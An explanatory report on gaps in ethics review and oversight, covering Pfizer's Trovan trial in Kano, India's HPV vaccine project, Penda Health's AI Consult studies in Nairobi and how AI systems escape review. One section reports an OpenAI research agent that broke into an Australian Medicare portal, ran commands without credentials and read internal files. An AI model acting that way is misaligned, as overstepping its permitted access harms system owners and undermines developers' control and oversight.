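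Anthropic's founders allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, in case the trustees themselves went wrong. The required majority was to grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). This resembles a government's power to overrule an ethics committee, except that the stockholders may profit from the decision. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how large the majority must now be. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards it, they could block any attempt to weaken the trust, and the trustees' independence would then depend partly on the goodwill of the managers they are supposed to check.

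## What goes wrong when nobody checks before or after approval?

An ethics committee can protect people only if researchers bring their studies to it and it keeps monitoring those studies after approval. In 1996 the drug company Pfizer tested an antibiotic on sick children in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Pfizer later cited the approval of a hospital ethics committee that did not exist when the trial began. In India, several committees approved a project that began in 2009 and gave girls a vaccine, but hardly anyone recorded how the girls fared afterwards.

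### Pfizer's trial in Kano

By Pfizer's count, the meningitis epidemic of 1996 killed at least 12,000 people in six months. The charity Doctors Without Borders was giving patients free treatment with approved antibiotics at a hospital in Kano. Pfizer set up a second clinic there to test Trovan, an antibiotic that US regulators had not yet approved. Stephens (2000) reported in *Drug Companies' Tests in Poor Countries Raise Ethical Questions*, a Washington Post investigation, that the company could not find enough meningitis patients in the United States. Its researchers prepared the study in six weeks, though a year or more was common in the United States, and left about three weeks after they arrived.

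Pfizer's researchers gave Trovan to 100 children and ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic, to another 100. Five of the children given Trovan died, as did six of those given ceftriaxone. Others became deaf, blind or lame, which meningitis can cause. *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*, a 2006 Washington Post story published in Deseret News, reports that there is no evidence that Trovan contributed to the deaths.

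Pfizer pointed out that the overall death rate, about 6%, compared well with rates in American hospitals. Death rates were similar for the two drugs, but families who sued the company alleged that it had given the ceftriaxone group only a third of the recommended dose, according to Judge Pauley's (2005) summary of their complaint in *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc*. If they were right, the comparison made Trovan look better than it was. The cases were settled, so no court ruled on the allegation.

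One of the five children who died on Trovan was a ten-year-old girl who weighed 41 pounds (under 19 kg). She got worse the day after her first dose and died on the third day without receiving any other antibiotic. Industry guidelines advised a second spinal tap after a day or so to check whether the drug was working, but Pfizer had made this test optional and did not perform it on her. The company replied that such a death could happen with any antibiotic and that its researchers had no reason to suspect the drug was failing. A committee that read the protocol could have asked when doctors would switch a worsening child to a proven medicine, though nobody can know whether another drug would have saved her.

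### The backdated letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required companies seeking drug approval based on foreign trials to show that an ethics committee had reviewed the trials in advance. Pfizer gave the FDA an approval letter from the hospital's committee, dated 28 March 1996, a week before the trial began.

The letter was false. *Pfizer Experiment Spurs Criminal Probe* (Stephens, 2001) reported that Abdulhamid Isa Dutse, the Nigerian doctor who had overseen the trial, said in a January 2001 interview that the letter was written as much as a year after the trial. He later admitted to a Nigerian government panel that he had created and backdated it. The Washington Post also found that the hospital had no ethics committee in March 1996, and that the letterhead dated from months after the trial.

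The families alleged that the letter was a response to an FDA audit in 1997, according to Pfizer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. If so, the FDA's rule led to a letter but no review. Pfizer said it had believed at the time that the trial followed proper procedure. After the newspaper's article, it investigated, found the letter "incorrect" and said it very much regretted what had happened.

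The hospital in Kano had no ethics committee, which anyone could have discovered by asking for the committee's minutes or a list of its members. As in Guinea-Bissau, where a committee did exist, an approval document was poor evidence that a valid meeting had taken place.

Pfizer has always said that it ran the trial with the full knowledge of the Nigerian government. The families partly supported this in their lawsuits, where they alleged that officials had asked the FDA to allow the export of Trovan and had assigned Nigerian doctors to the project. But a former head of Nigeria's drug regulator told the panel that his agency had known nothing about the trial. Both accounts could be true if Pfizer dealt with some officials but not those responsible for drug trials. Amir Imam Yola, a Nigerian doctor who said he was present, told the Post that he thought the experiment was "a bad thing" but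 did not object because it seemed to have official backing in what was then a military dictatorship.

The evidence on consent is similarly incomplete. Pfizer had no signed forms, but said local nurses had explained the study and parents had agreed orally. A laboratory technician who worked on the study said the patients did not know whether it was research. Oral consent can be valid where many parents cannot read, but without a witness or a written note, nobody can later confirm what the nurses told them.

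### Fifteen years to the first payment

Nigeria's health minister appointed the panel after the Post published its investigation in December 2000. The panel concluded that this was "an illegal trial of an unregistered drug" and that Pfizer's American office had controlled it, with Dutse as principal investigator "only by name". The government did not release the report, but the Post obtained a leaked copy five years later. The families' lawyers had traced another copy to a government safe, but then heard that someone had stolen it.

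The courts were slow too. A lawsuit in Kano lost one judge when he was removed from the bench over another case, and a second when he withdrew for personal reasons. The plaintiffs dropped the suit in 2002, though Pauley found that they had caused some of the delays. He dismissed the American case twice before an appeals court revived it in January 2009 by two votes to one. The appeals court had to assume that the families' allegations were true, so its ruling did not establish what had happened in Kano.

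Pfizer settled with Kano State in 2009 and denied wrongdoing. It agreed to provide up to $35 million for participants, $30 million for health projects and $10 million for the state's legal costs, and Kano dropped its civil and criminal cases. The last American cases ended in February 2011 with a settlement that used the same fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pfizer Settles Remaining District Court Litigation on Trovan Nigerian Clinical Trial* (2011).

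The BBC's *Pfizer: Nigeria drug trial victims get compensation* reports that the first four families then received $175,000 each. Establishing who was entitled to money had taken two years and DNA tests. Pfizer's doctors had returned only once to examine the children and had not tracked their long-term recovery. Regular follow-up might have made the children easier to find and shown how many had lasting injuries.

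According to *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?*, the trial also fed suspicion of Western health programmes in northern Nigeria before people there boycotted the polio vaccine.

### A vaccine project with many approvals

PATH, an American non-profit, wanted to find out how India could deliver a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation paid for the project, and Merck and GSK donated their vaccines, which India had licensed in 2008. In the summer of 2009 health workers began vaccinating girls aged 10 to 14 in one district of Andhra Pradesh and one of Gujarat. They gave 24,777 girls at least one dose.

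Many bodies approved this project. The Government of India's *Final Report of the Committee appointed by the Govt. of India* (2011), an official inquiry report, lists three ethics committees that approved the vaccination phase, one for each of the two states and one in the United States. The national drug regulator, a health ministry screening committee and several advisory groups also approved the project.

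They approved a "post-licensure observational study". Four of its five main outcomes concerned safety, such as how many girls had serious reactions and how quickly health workers reported them. Yet the protocol had no special form for reactions, no diary card for families to note symptoms, and no follow-up of the girls. It relied on the routine reporting system of India's immunisation programme. A. K. Dutta, a paediatrician who assisted the inquiry, thought someone should have checked whether that system worked in the two districts before designing the study around it.

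The reporting system apparently did not work. Pain where the needle went in is the most common minor reaction to any injected vaccine. Health workers gave about 72,000 doses, yet Dutta found only ten reports of such pain, all after first doses in Andhra Pradesh. If the vaccine had caused a serious reaction in one girl in 5,000, about five girls would have had one. Families are more likely to report a seizure than a sore arm, but with a system this poor, nobody could be confident of hearing about all five.

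The three ethics committees could have noticed this before the first injection. They did not need to know anything about the virus to ask how PATH would find out if a girl became ill. A layperson could also have asked why PATH had insurance for itself but none for the girls.

### Seven deaths and two investigations

Local newspapers reported in early 2010 that some vaccinated girls had died. The authorities suspended the project, and the health ministry set up the inquiry. It examined seven deaths, five in Andhra Pradesh and two in Gujarat. Two girls had swallowed pesticide, one had drowned in a well and one had died of a snake bite. Two had probably died of severe malaria, and the last had died of an illness the inquiry considered unrelated to the vaccine.

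The inquiry concluded that the deaths were "most probably unrelated to the vaccine", although it could not establish every cause with certainty. The deaths had no common pattern, and death rates among girls of that age had not risen in either district. But health workers had reported four of the seven deaths late. If the vaccine had been dangerous, the delay could have exposed more girls to it.

Consent was worse in Andhra Pradesh than in Gujarat. The head of the government's health research department told a parliamentary committee that there had been gross violations of the rules there. SabrangIndia's *What's Bill Gates up to?* (2024), an opinion piece critical of the project, counts 2,763 consent forms there that school hostel wardens had signed. Looking after a girl during term does not in itself give a warden her parents' authority to enter her in a study. Parents who could not write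 marked another 1,948 forms with a thumbprint, so how informed their consent was depended on what someone had read to them.

The inquiry found no major ethical violation, only "several minor deficiencies". The parliamentary committee's report, *Alleged Irregularities in the Conduct of Studies* (Parliament of India, 2013), was much harsher. It accused PATH of calling a clinical trial an observational study to avoid strict rules and open a market for the manufacturers. The label mattered because the clinical trial rules required researchers to report serious reactions by a deadline and the sponsor to pay for treatment and compensation if the trial injured anyone. India's drug regulator thought those rules should apply but did little to enforce them.

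PATH rejected the parliamentary report and, according to The Hindu, denied that there had been violations. It said the project, part of a four-country programme, had explored ways to deliver the vaccine and provided evidence to help governments decide whether to introduce it (Koul, 2013, *PATH rejects standing commitee's report on cervical cancer project*). This stated purpose is consistent with the documents that parliament quoted. Those documents also show that PATH hoped to help bring the vaccine into India's public programme. That would have benefited the manufacturers, but a public health organisation could want it for its own reasons.

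Parliament's criticism of conflicts of interest was better supported. The Indian Council of Medical Research, which writes the country's ethical guidelines for research, had advised PATH on the project and helped to arrange it. The state health commissioners were co-investigators, so they were running the study while also in charge of the health workers who should have reported harm. The ministry had also not asked the inquiry's members for written declarations of interest. Parliament checked one member and found that Merck was funding a trial of the same vaccine in her department.

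That conflict is a reason to be cautious about the inquiry's mild verdict on ethics, but less reason to doubt its conclusion about the deaths, which rested partly on autopsies and local death rates. Parliament complained that nobody had investigated the deaths in depth and suggested that the vaccine might have caused suicidal thoughts, but offered little evidence beyond the fact that some drugs do. India has since tightened its rules on trials and begun to offer free HPV vaccine to 14-year-old girls nationwide, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt launches free nationwide HPV vaccination for 14-year-old girls*.

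### Why committees give up monitoring first

Few committees would have caught these problems after approval. In the 2004 survey by Kass and colleagues, eight of the 12 African committees did not review approved studies yearly. Two did so only when a funder required it or the lead researcher asked, and two did so routinely, both because a trainee returning from Johns Hopkins had introduced the practice. Monitoring was not much better in a later study of another region. *Capacity mapping of national ethics committees in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* found that nine of 15 committees reported an inadequate ability to monitor approved protocols.

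One of the professionals in the African survey blamed a lack of money. The committee in the earlier example earns $14,560 a year from 40 studies. If two members spent a day visiting each study, with transport at $100 per visit, the visits would cost $4,000 and take 80 days of members' time, which a committee of unpaid volunteers could not easily manage.

But money does not explain why so many committees also skipped the yearly review. Two members can each read a short progress report in half an hour, so 40 studies take 40 hours in total, or less than four hours a year for each member of an 11-person committee. Committees more likely skipped the review because nobody was waiting for the result. A researcher who needs an approval letter will telephone the committee until it arrives, because without it she cannot get a grant and perhaps cannot publish. Once she has the letter, a missed review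 does not delay her work. A committee that has already collected its fee also gains nothing from a second look, and may find a problem it then has to deal with.

That explanation also fits the two committees that did yearly reviews when a funder or researcher wanted them, since they were evidently able to do these reviews.

Yearly reviews would not have helped in Kano, where the trial lasted a few weeks. A committee there would have needed a member on the ward, or a rule that researchers report every death within a day or two. How often a committee checks a study should depend on how quickly the study can hurt someone.

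### What one approval covers in AI

Approval covers less for AI than for a drug trial because an AI system keeps changing after it is reviewed. A trial protocol names the drug, the dose and the patients, and the researchers need the committee's permission to change them. An AI developer can retrain a model after release or connect it to new tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. With internet access, a model might be able to break into a website, which it could not do when it could only write text. Customers also use models in ways the developer never tested.

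Reviewing every change would be slow. If a developer updated a model every month and each version needed the three weeks that METR had with o3, testers would spend 36 weeks a year on one product. They would therefore have to decide which changes are large enough to need a new review, as ethics committees do when they distinguish a new dose from a new phone number on the consent form.

Even approving a single AI task covers less than approving a trial. A trial protocol sets out what the researchers will do at each step. An AI agent is a model that acts on its own over many steps, and people usually give it a goal and let it work out the steps, so it can behave harmfully even when the goal is harmless.

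### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a national health institute, but failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

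This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A rule requiring approval before release would therefore not have applied to it, unless the rule also covered the company's own use of its models. A reviewer who saw only the assigned task would have had no obvious reason to object.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the message until their daily check the following afternoon, 84 days after the breach. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

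In the email, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

The government made the breach public on 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

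A shortage of money hardly explains OpenAI's delay, so the company lacks the excuse a poor committee has. AI agents also leave far better records than the Kano trial did, since a computer can log every step. But for nearly two months nobody outside the company was expecting a report on what its agents had done, much as nobody outside a hospital waits for a yearly review. The delays in Australia happened because the warning arrived in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

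### Reporting duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for a first report. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Act has a separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to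 postpone the main rules for those systems.

If OpenAI was right that the agent saw no patient data, the Medicare breach probably did not meet the Act's definition. It fits better under the code's category of cybersecurity breaches, though whether it was serious enough is debatable. Either way, OpenAI's report would have gone to Brussels, and the rule would not have required the company to tell Australia.

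California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering loss of control over a model, or theft of one, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads program files on a statistics server is unlikely to qualify.

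OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If Australia had required companies to report any break-in to a government system within 15 days of discovering it, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. The 54 days between the breach and that record might not have counted towards the deadline. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer no reason to look sooner, so a company that rarely examines its logs could obey the rule and still report months after the break-in.

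### Who can check a developer's report?

Services Australia could test part of OpenAI's account itself. Its security staff confirmed within five days of the email that the weakness was real. If it had kept good server logs, it could also compare them with OpenAI's description of which files the agent had read. But it could not search OpenAI's billions of runs for attempts on other systems.

The AI Office has more power, because the Commission can compel access. But officials must first have a reason to ask. If a company does not report an incident, officials depend on a victim, an outside expert or an employee to notice it and come forward. California's SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, and it protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let the emergency office inspect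 a developer's logs. Incident reports are confidential, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

Drug regulators can compare a company's results with the original patient records. When US regulators examined the data from Kano, they found dozens of discrepancies. Pfizer had a strong reason to cooperate because it needed their approval to sell Trovan. The European Commission has some comparable leverage because it can require a company to restrict or withdraw an AI model. Australia had no such leverage over OpenAI in September 2026, when its government was still planning to introduce an AI safety law the following year.

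## Do ethics committees review AI systems used in poorer countries?

Ethics committees review an AI system only if somebody is using it for research. Uganda's national guidelines define research as a systematic investigation "designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge", according to *Researchers experience of using the regulatory affairs information system (RAIS)*. Under a definition like this, a hospital needs a committee's approval to test whether other hospitals should use an AI system, but usually doesn't need it to buy the same system for treating its own patients, even if nobody knows how well the system works there.

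Ayub Twaha, vice-chairman of Uganda's medical and dental council, said that AI was already being used without regulation in many branches of medicine, including dentistry, where it helps to interpret X-rays. Sanyu FM's *Experts Discuss AI Governance Toolkit for Health* reports that he also described more than three-quarters of the country's medical staff as ignorant about AI.

There is good reason to treat research differently from ordinary care. A doctor is supposed to do what is best for the patient, while a researcher also wants data, and the two aims can conflict. Ordinary care has other safeguards, such as professional licences, and a clinic could not practically ask a committee to review every new thermometer. But a clinic can adopt a largely untested AI system as easily as it can a thermometer.

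In 2021 Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues, in *Governing AI-Driven Health Research*, examined whether review boards could oversee AI in health research. Phoebe Friesen pointed out that the boards see only protocols that count as research, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. Her group recommended considering risk and uncertainty when deciding what needs oversight. By that standard, an untested program for reading X-rays would need review whether the hospital was studying it or merely using it. But Friesen acknowledged that many of the recommendations concerned things boards and researchers had little power to change.

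### The AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used much the same AI tool on both sides of this line. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, which used a large language model to comment on a patient's notes when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice.

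A new version in January 2025 ran in the background and checked the notes as the clinician wrote them. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician had to acknowledge a red one before continuing. From 30 January to 18 April, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda treated the rollout as an improvement to its service, but Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, treated their study of the results as research.

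*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) lists approvals from the ethics committee of Amref Health Africa (a Nairobi health charity), the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County, as well as a research licence from the national science commission. This was much more scrutiny than most software gets. But the ethics committee decided that patients did not need to give separate consent, because the study used routine records without names and did not change the care they would receive during the rollout. It accepted Penda's general consent form, which covered research on such records.

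Patients agreed to that form in 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits, and the researchers left the other 11,664 out of their analysis. Penda had assigned the AI tool to clinicians, so a patient who declined the form could still be seen by a clinician who was using it. This presumably happened in about half of the excluded visits.

The committee's reasoning makes sense if Penda would have introduced the tool the same way without a study. But the approval number is from 2024, so the study was apparently being prepared before the rollout began. A company could abuse this argument by calling an experiment a rollout and then asking permission only to analyse the records. In Penda's case the risk was probably low, since clinicians made the final decisions and Penda monitored the tool for harm.

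On 22 April, four days after that study ended, a randomised trial of an almost identical tool began at Penda's clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes much stronger protections for patients in this trial. The same Amref committee approved it, but this time researchers told patients about the AI and obtained written consent. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 refused. The researchers had to report deaths and other serious events to the ethics committees within 48 hours, and an independent safety board could recommend stopping the trial. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, which had also run the Indian HPV project, sponsored it.

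The tool was back in ordinary use after the trial. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credited the AI with helping her catch something she would have missed on any other day. The boy did not need to be in a study to benefit, and a delay for another ethics review could have harmed him. But if the tool had given Njeri bad advice, the trial's requirement to tell an ethics committee within 48 hours would no longer have applied.

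### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors rate a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis.

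The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helped.

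The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and record more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An expert panel judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The researchers linked no serious harm to the tool but warned that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

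Differences in how Penda introduced the tool may also explain some of the gap between the studies. In the first month of the rollout, clinicians with AI Consult left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they compared with others. The trial added no such incentives. A health ministry that receives the software without the coaching might get less from it than Penda did.

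Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that the first study's headline figures drew the global development community's attention. Anyone who bought the tool because of those figures would have expected more than the trial found. A clinic needs a committee's approval, a research licence and the county's permission to run such a trial, but it may need none of them to install the tool without measuring its effects. These requirements protect research participants, but they also discourage clinics from testing whether a tool works.

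### A programme for 1,000 clinics

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in money and technology to a much larger deployment. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the aim as strengthening primary care at 1,000 African clinics. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that the programme is due to reach them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

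The backers called the programme a "pilot" (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). A pilot meant to learn whether the tools work looks like research and should go to an ethics committee, but one meant to treat patients as the first stage of a rollout may not have to. It is not publicly clear which ethics committees, if any, have reviewed the programme, or how many clinics it had reached by late 2026.

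The foundation's support for AI has grown since then. In July, Rwanda's New Times listed Horizon 1000 among the major projects the foundation funds there, in an article allAfrica republished as *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). In September, the foundation announced plans to spend $1 billion over two years on AI in health, education and farming, according to Rinaldi's *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA* (2026).

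Bill Gates argues that Africa should have AI from the early stages of its development. He warned in Rwanda that health inequalities would grow if Africa had to wait until richer countries had benefited (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026)). This is a serious argument where doctors are scarce, since delay harms patients too. It is stronger for a tool shown to help patients than for one only shown to improve their medical notes.

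The foundation had also paid for the Nairobi trial. The researchers submitted their paper in December 2025, a month before the announcement, but the journal did not accept it until June. Officials who had to judge the programme in January may therefore have seen only the more favourable study. But Horizon 1000 may use different tools and newer models.

Penda's clinics average about 62 visits a day each, so a programme of 1,000 equally busy clinics would have about 23 million visits a year. If a third of those visits produced a red alert, roughly as at Penda, and 4% of the alerts gave poor advice, there would be about 300,000 poor alerts a year. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes and clinicians can ignore an alert, but someone should count the alerts that give poor advice.

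The programme is also large enough to answer questions that the Nairobi trial could not, if it introduced the tool at 500 randomly chosen clinics first and compared them with the rest. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. At Penda's rate, 1,000 clinics would see that many in two days. A programme run this way would clearly be research, and ethics committees would have to review it.

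### Do committees feel able to judge AI?

Committees in Africa have begun to receive AI studies, and many of their members feel unprepared. For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 15 members and ten heads of administration from ten Tanzanian committees between October 2023 and June 2024. Only one of the 15 members was an information technologist. The committees' written procedures did not deal specifically with AI, and most of the training covered conventional research. One administrator said their office could check that the forms were complete but lacked the capacity to judge whether an algorithm was fair.

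The committees often turned to outside experts, who could be hard to schedule. Another administrator said that, with the current staff and money, following up AI studies after approval was "nearly impossible". A long-standing shortage of funds made this worse and already left some protocols waiting two or three months for review.

*Ethical oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Nigerian Healthcare*, by Olawade, David-Olawade and colleagues, reports similar complaints from committee members at public teaching hospitals in south-west Nigeria. According to Lee's (2026) summary, committees at five hospitals were only starting to see AI studies, and their members felt unprepared to judge bias, data reuse and data transfers abroad. Haule and colleagues also cite *Ethical review of AI health research* (2025), a study of Ugandan committees, as evidence that committees in East Africa commonly rely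 on outside experts.

These studies record how people feel about their abilities. The Tanzanian researchers did not watch committees review AI protocols, so they could not tell how often a lack of expertise led to a bad decision.

Committee members need little technical knowledge to ask some of the most useful questions. Suppose a company reports that its diagnostic tool was right for 950 of 1,000 patients, or 95%. The tool could have been right for 880 of the 900 adults but only 70 of the 100 children. A nurse or a lawyer could discover this by asking for the results by age group. Members could also ask who will look for mistakes after the launch and what happens when the company replaces the model. They would still need a specialist to judge whether the company had tested the tool properly.

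### New guidance from India and WHO

The Indian Council of Medical Research published guidelines on AI in health research and care in 2023, when India had no regulatory framework for it. The guidelines set out how committees should review AI studies and include a checklist and a detailed section on consent. In Uganda, a team led by the bioethicist Sylvia Nabukenya wrote a guide for committees that review AI proposals, according to Makerere University's *Sylvia Nabukenya-Kazooba*. *Uganda strengthens research ethics oversight* (Lutaaya, 2026) reported that the university and the national science council were preparing committees for AI and other new fields in July 2026. Such guidance can help committee members review the studies they receive, but it does not give them a way to review AI systems that nobody submits.

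WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (July 2026) suggests that the definition of research may need to expand, perhaps to include developing a commercial product or adapting a large model for local use. Developers may not realise that such work is research on people. WHO also warns that an AI product can reach the market within 12 months of the research behind it, so a problem that reviewers miss can quickly affect many patients.

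WHO doesn't tell committees exactly which AI projects to review. One approach it describes is to sort projects by risk, send the riskier ones to a full committee and perhaps give the rest a quicker review. Friesen and colleagues proposed a similar approach. The results depend on who sorts the projects, because a company that classifies its own product has a reason to call it low-risk. WHO suggests committees could ask for an independent risk assessment.

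### Who should check AI that isn't part of a study?

Governments could extend the committees' remit to risky AI systems in ordinary care. Committees already know how to ask about consent and harm, and they can refuse permission before anyone uses a system. But WHO warns that if their remit grew, the volume of AI research could overwhelm them even before they took on ordinary services. A service also has no end date, so a committee would have to monitor it for years, and committees are worst at monitoring. Extending their remit would make sense only for a few high-risk systems, and only with money to monitor them.

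Data protection regulators have legal powers and can act after a system is in use. WHO cites the case of DeepMind, Google's AI company, which received identifiable patient records from Britain's National Health Service without explicit consent or review by an ethics committee. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospital trust involved had broken the law. But data protection laws generally don't cover fully anonymised data. AI Consult removed patients' names and contact details before sending their notes to the model. These laws also deal mainly with privacy rather than whether a tool recommends the right drug.

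Medical device regulators are better placed to assess whether a tool is safe and works. But Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so it did not review the tool before the trial. The government could widen that remit by law, but the regulator would still have to deal with changes after approval, because Penda designed AI Consult to switch easily to a different model.

A regulator could require a short test whenever the model changed, instead of repeating the full review. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release 2,000 anonymised cases from the trial with experts' ratings, and a regulator could have doctors compare the new model's advice on such cases with the old model's. The regulator would need to keep some cases secret, because developers might otherwise train their models on the test.

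The remaining option is to review a system when a government or clinic decides to buy or accept it. Every deployment requires that decision, whether or not anyone calls it research. The buyer can ask for evidence before signing and write conditions into the contract, so this option may not need a new law. Its weakness is that the buyer usually wants the system, and a ministry that depends on a donor for other health programmes may not want to question a system that donor offers as a gift.

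Small purchases and donations could also escape procurement checks. The model behind AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in the trial, or roughly $15,000 a year for all of Penda's visits. A rule that applied only above a set price might not cover it, so it would be better to base the threshold on the number of patients. Haule and colleagues add that Tanzania's procurement rules, like its ethics rules, were largely designed for conventional technology.

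Procurement is probably the best place to start overseeing AI in a country with few AI specialists, because one good review could cover every clinic in a programme. A health ministry accepting a tool for 1,000 clinics could require the donor to pay for an independent evaluation, report serious errors within a fixed time and give notice before changing the model. The ministry could also introduce the tool in stages and send the plan for comparing clinics to an ethics committee, because the comparison would be research, which these committees were set up to review.

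## Which efforts to strengthen committees worked?

For more than two decades, donors and governments have tried to improve research ethics committees by training members, writing laws, accrediting committees and supplying software. Many of these efforts changed how committees work, and some of the changes lasted after the funding ended. Hardly anyone has measured whether study participants became safer as a result.

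### Training

The US Fogarty International Center awarded more than $40 million for research ethics in poorer countries between 2000 and 2012, according to *The features and qualities of online training modules in research ethics*. Nearly half the grants supported training in sub-Saharan Africa. One of them paid for the Johns Hopkins programme whose graduates described their committees in the 2004 survey. *Evaluating institutional capacity for research ethics in Africa* reports that participants trained for six months in the United States, then went home to carry out their own projects.

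Individual graduates seem to have had large effects. Among the 12 committees that Kass and colleagues surveyed, graduates founded two, wrote the procedures of five, and set up the system for reviewing changes to approved studies in four. One of the new committees relied on its founder's own laptop. Two committees began to require review of every protocol only after their graduate came home.

These results probably overstate what training can do. Several of the graduates already wanted to strengthen their committees, so some might have done so without the course, and the paper has no comparison group of committees without a graduate. The graduates also supplied the data and helped to write the paper. Many of the committees were new, and it is easier to write a committee's first procedures than to improve the habits of an old one. The graduates also had months of teaching and a small grant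 to spend when they returned, neither of which a two-day workshop offers.

Kass and colleagues thought that one person could not make lasting change without the institution's support. In a reply to a reader's letter, *Research Ethics Committees in Africa* (2007), they added that more trained people would never be a guarantee in themselves. Johns Hopkins changed its approach in 2010 and began working with whole universities in Botswana, Uganda and Zambia.

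Trained people also leave. Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013), in *Building research capacity in Botswana*, report that local employers who sent staff on formal ethics courses often lost them to better-paid jobs at regional or international organisations. The few trained staff who stayed had to serve on several committees at once.

In *Health Research Ethics in Southern Africa*, Essack, Ndebele and colleagues (2025) review the results of later Fogarty programmes. A South African master's degree had 45 graduates from 13 countries between 2007 and 2020, most of whom now hold influential positions in research ethics. A diploma at Stellenbosch University had 40 graduates from ten countries. Several of the people who wrote the review ran the programmes, and the review reports graduates, publications and careers, but not whether committees made better decisions.

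The programme in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows what can happen when a grant ends. The Kinshasa School of Public Health started a master's course in bioethics, and 19 students completed it. In 2015 the school decided to close the course because it could not afford to continue without American money. But the people it had trained helped to write the country's first national guidelines on research ethics and won two European grants. The guidelines can remain in use without a yearly budget, although people still have to apply them.

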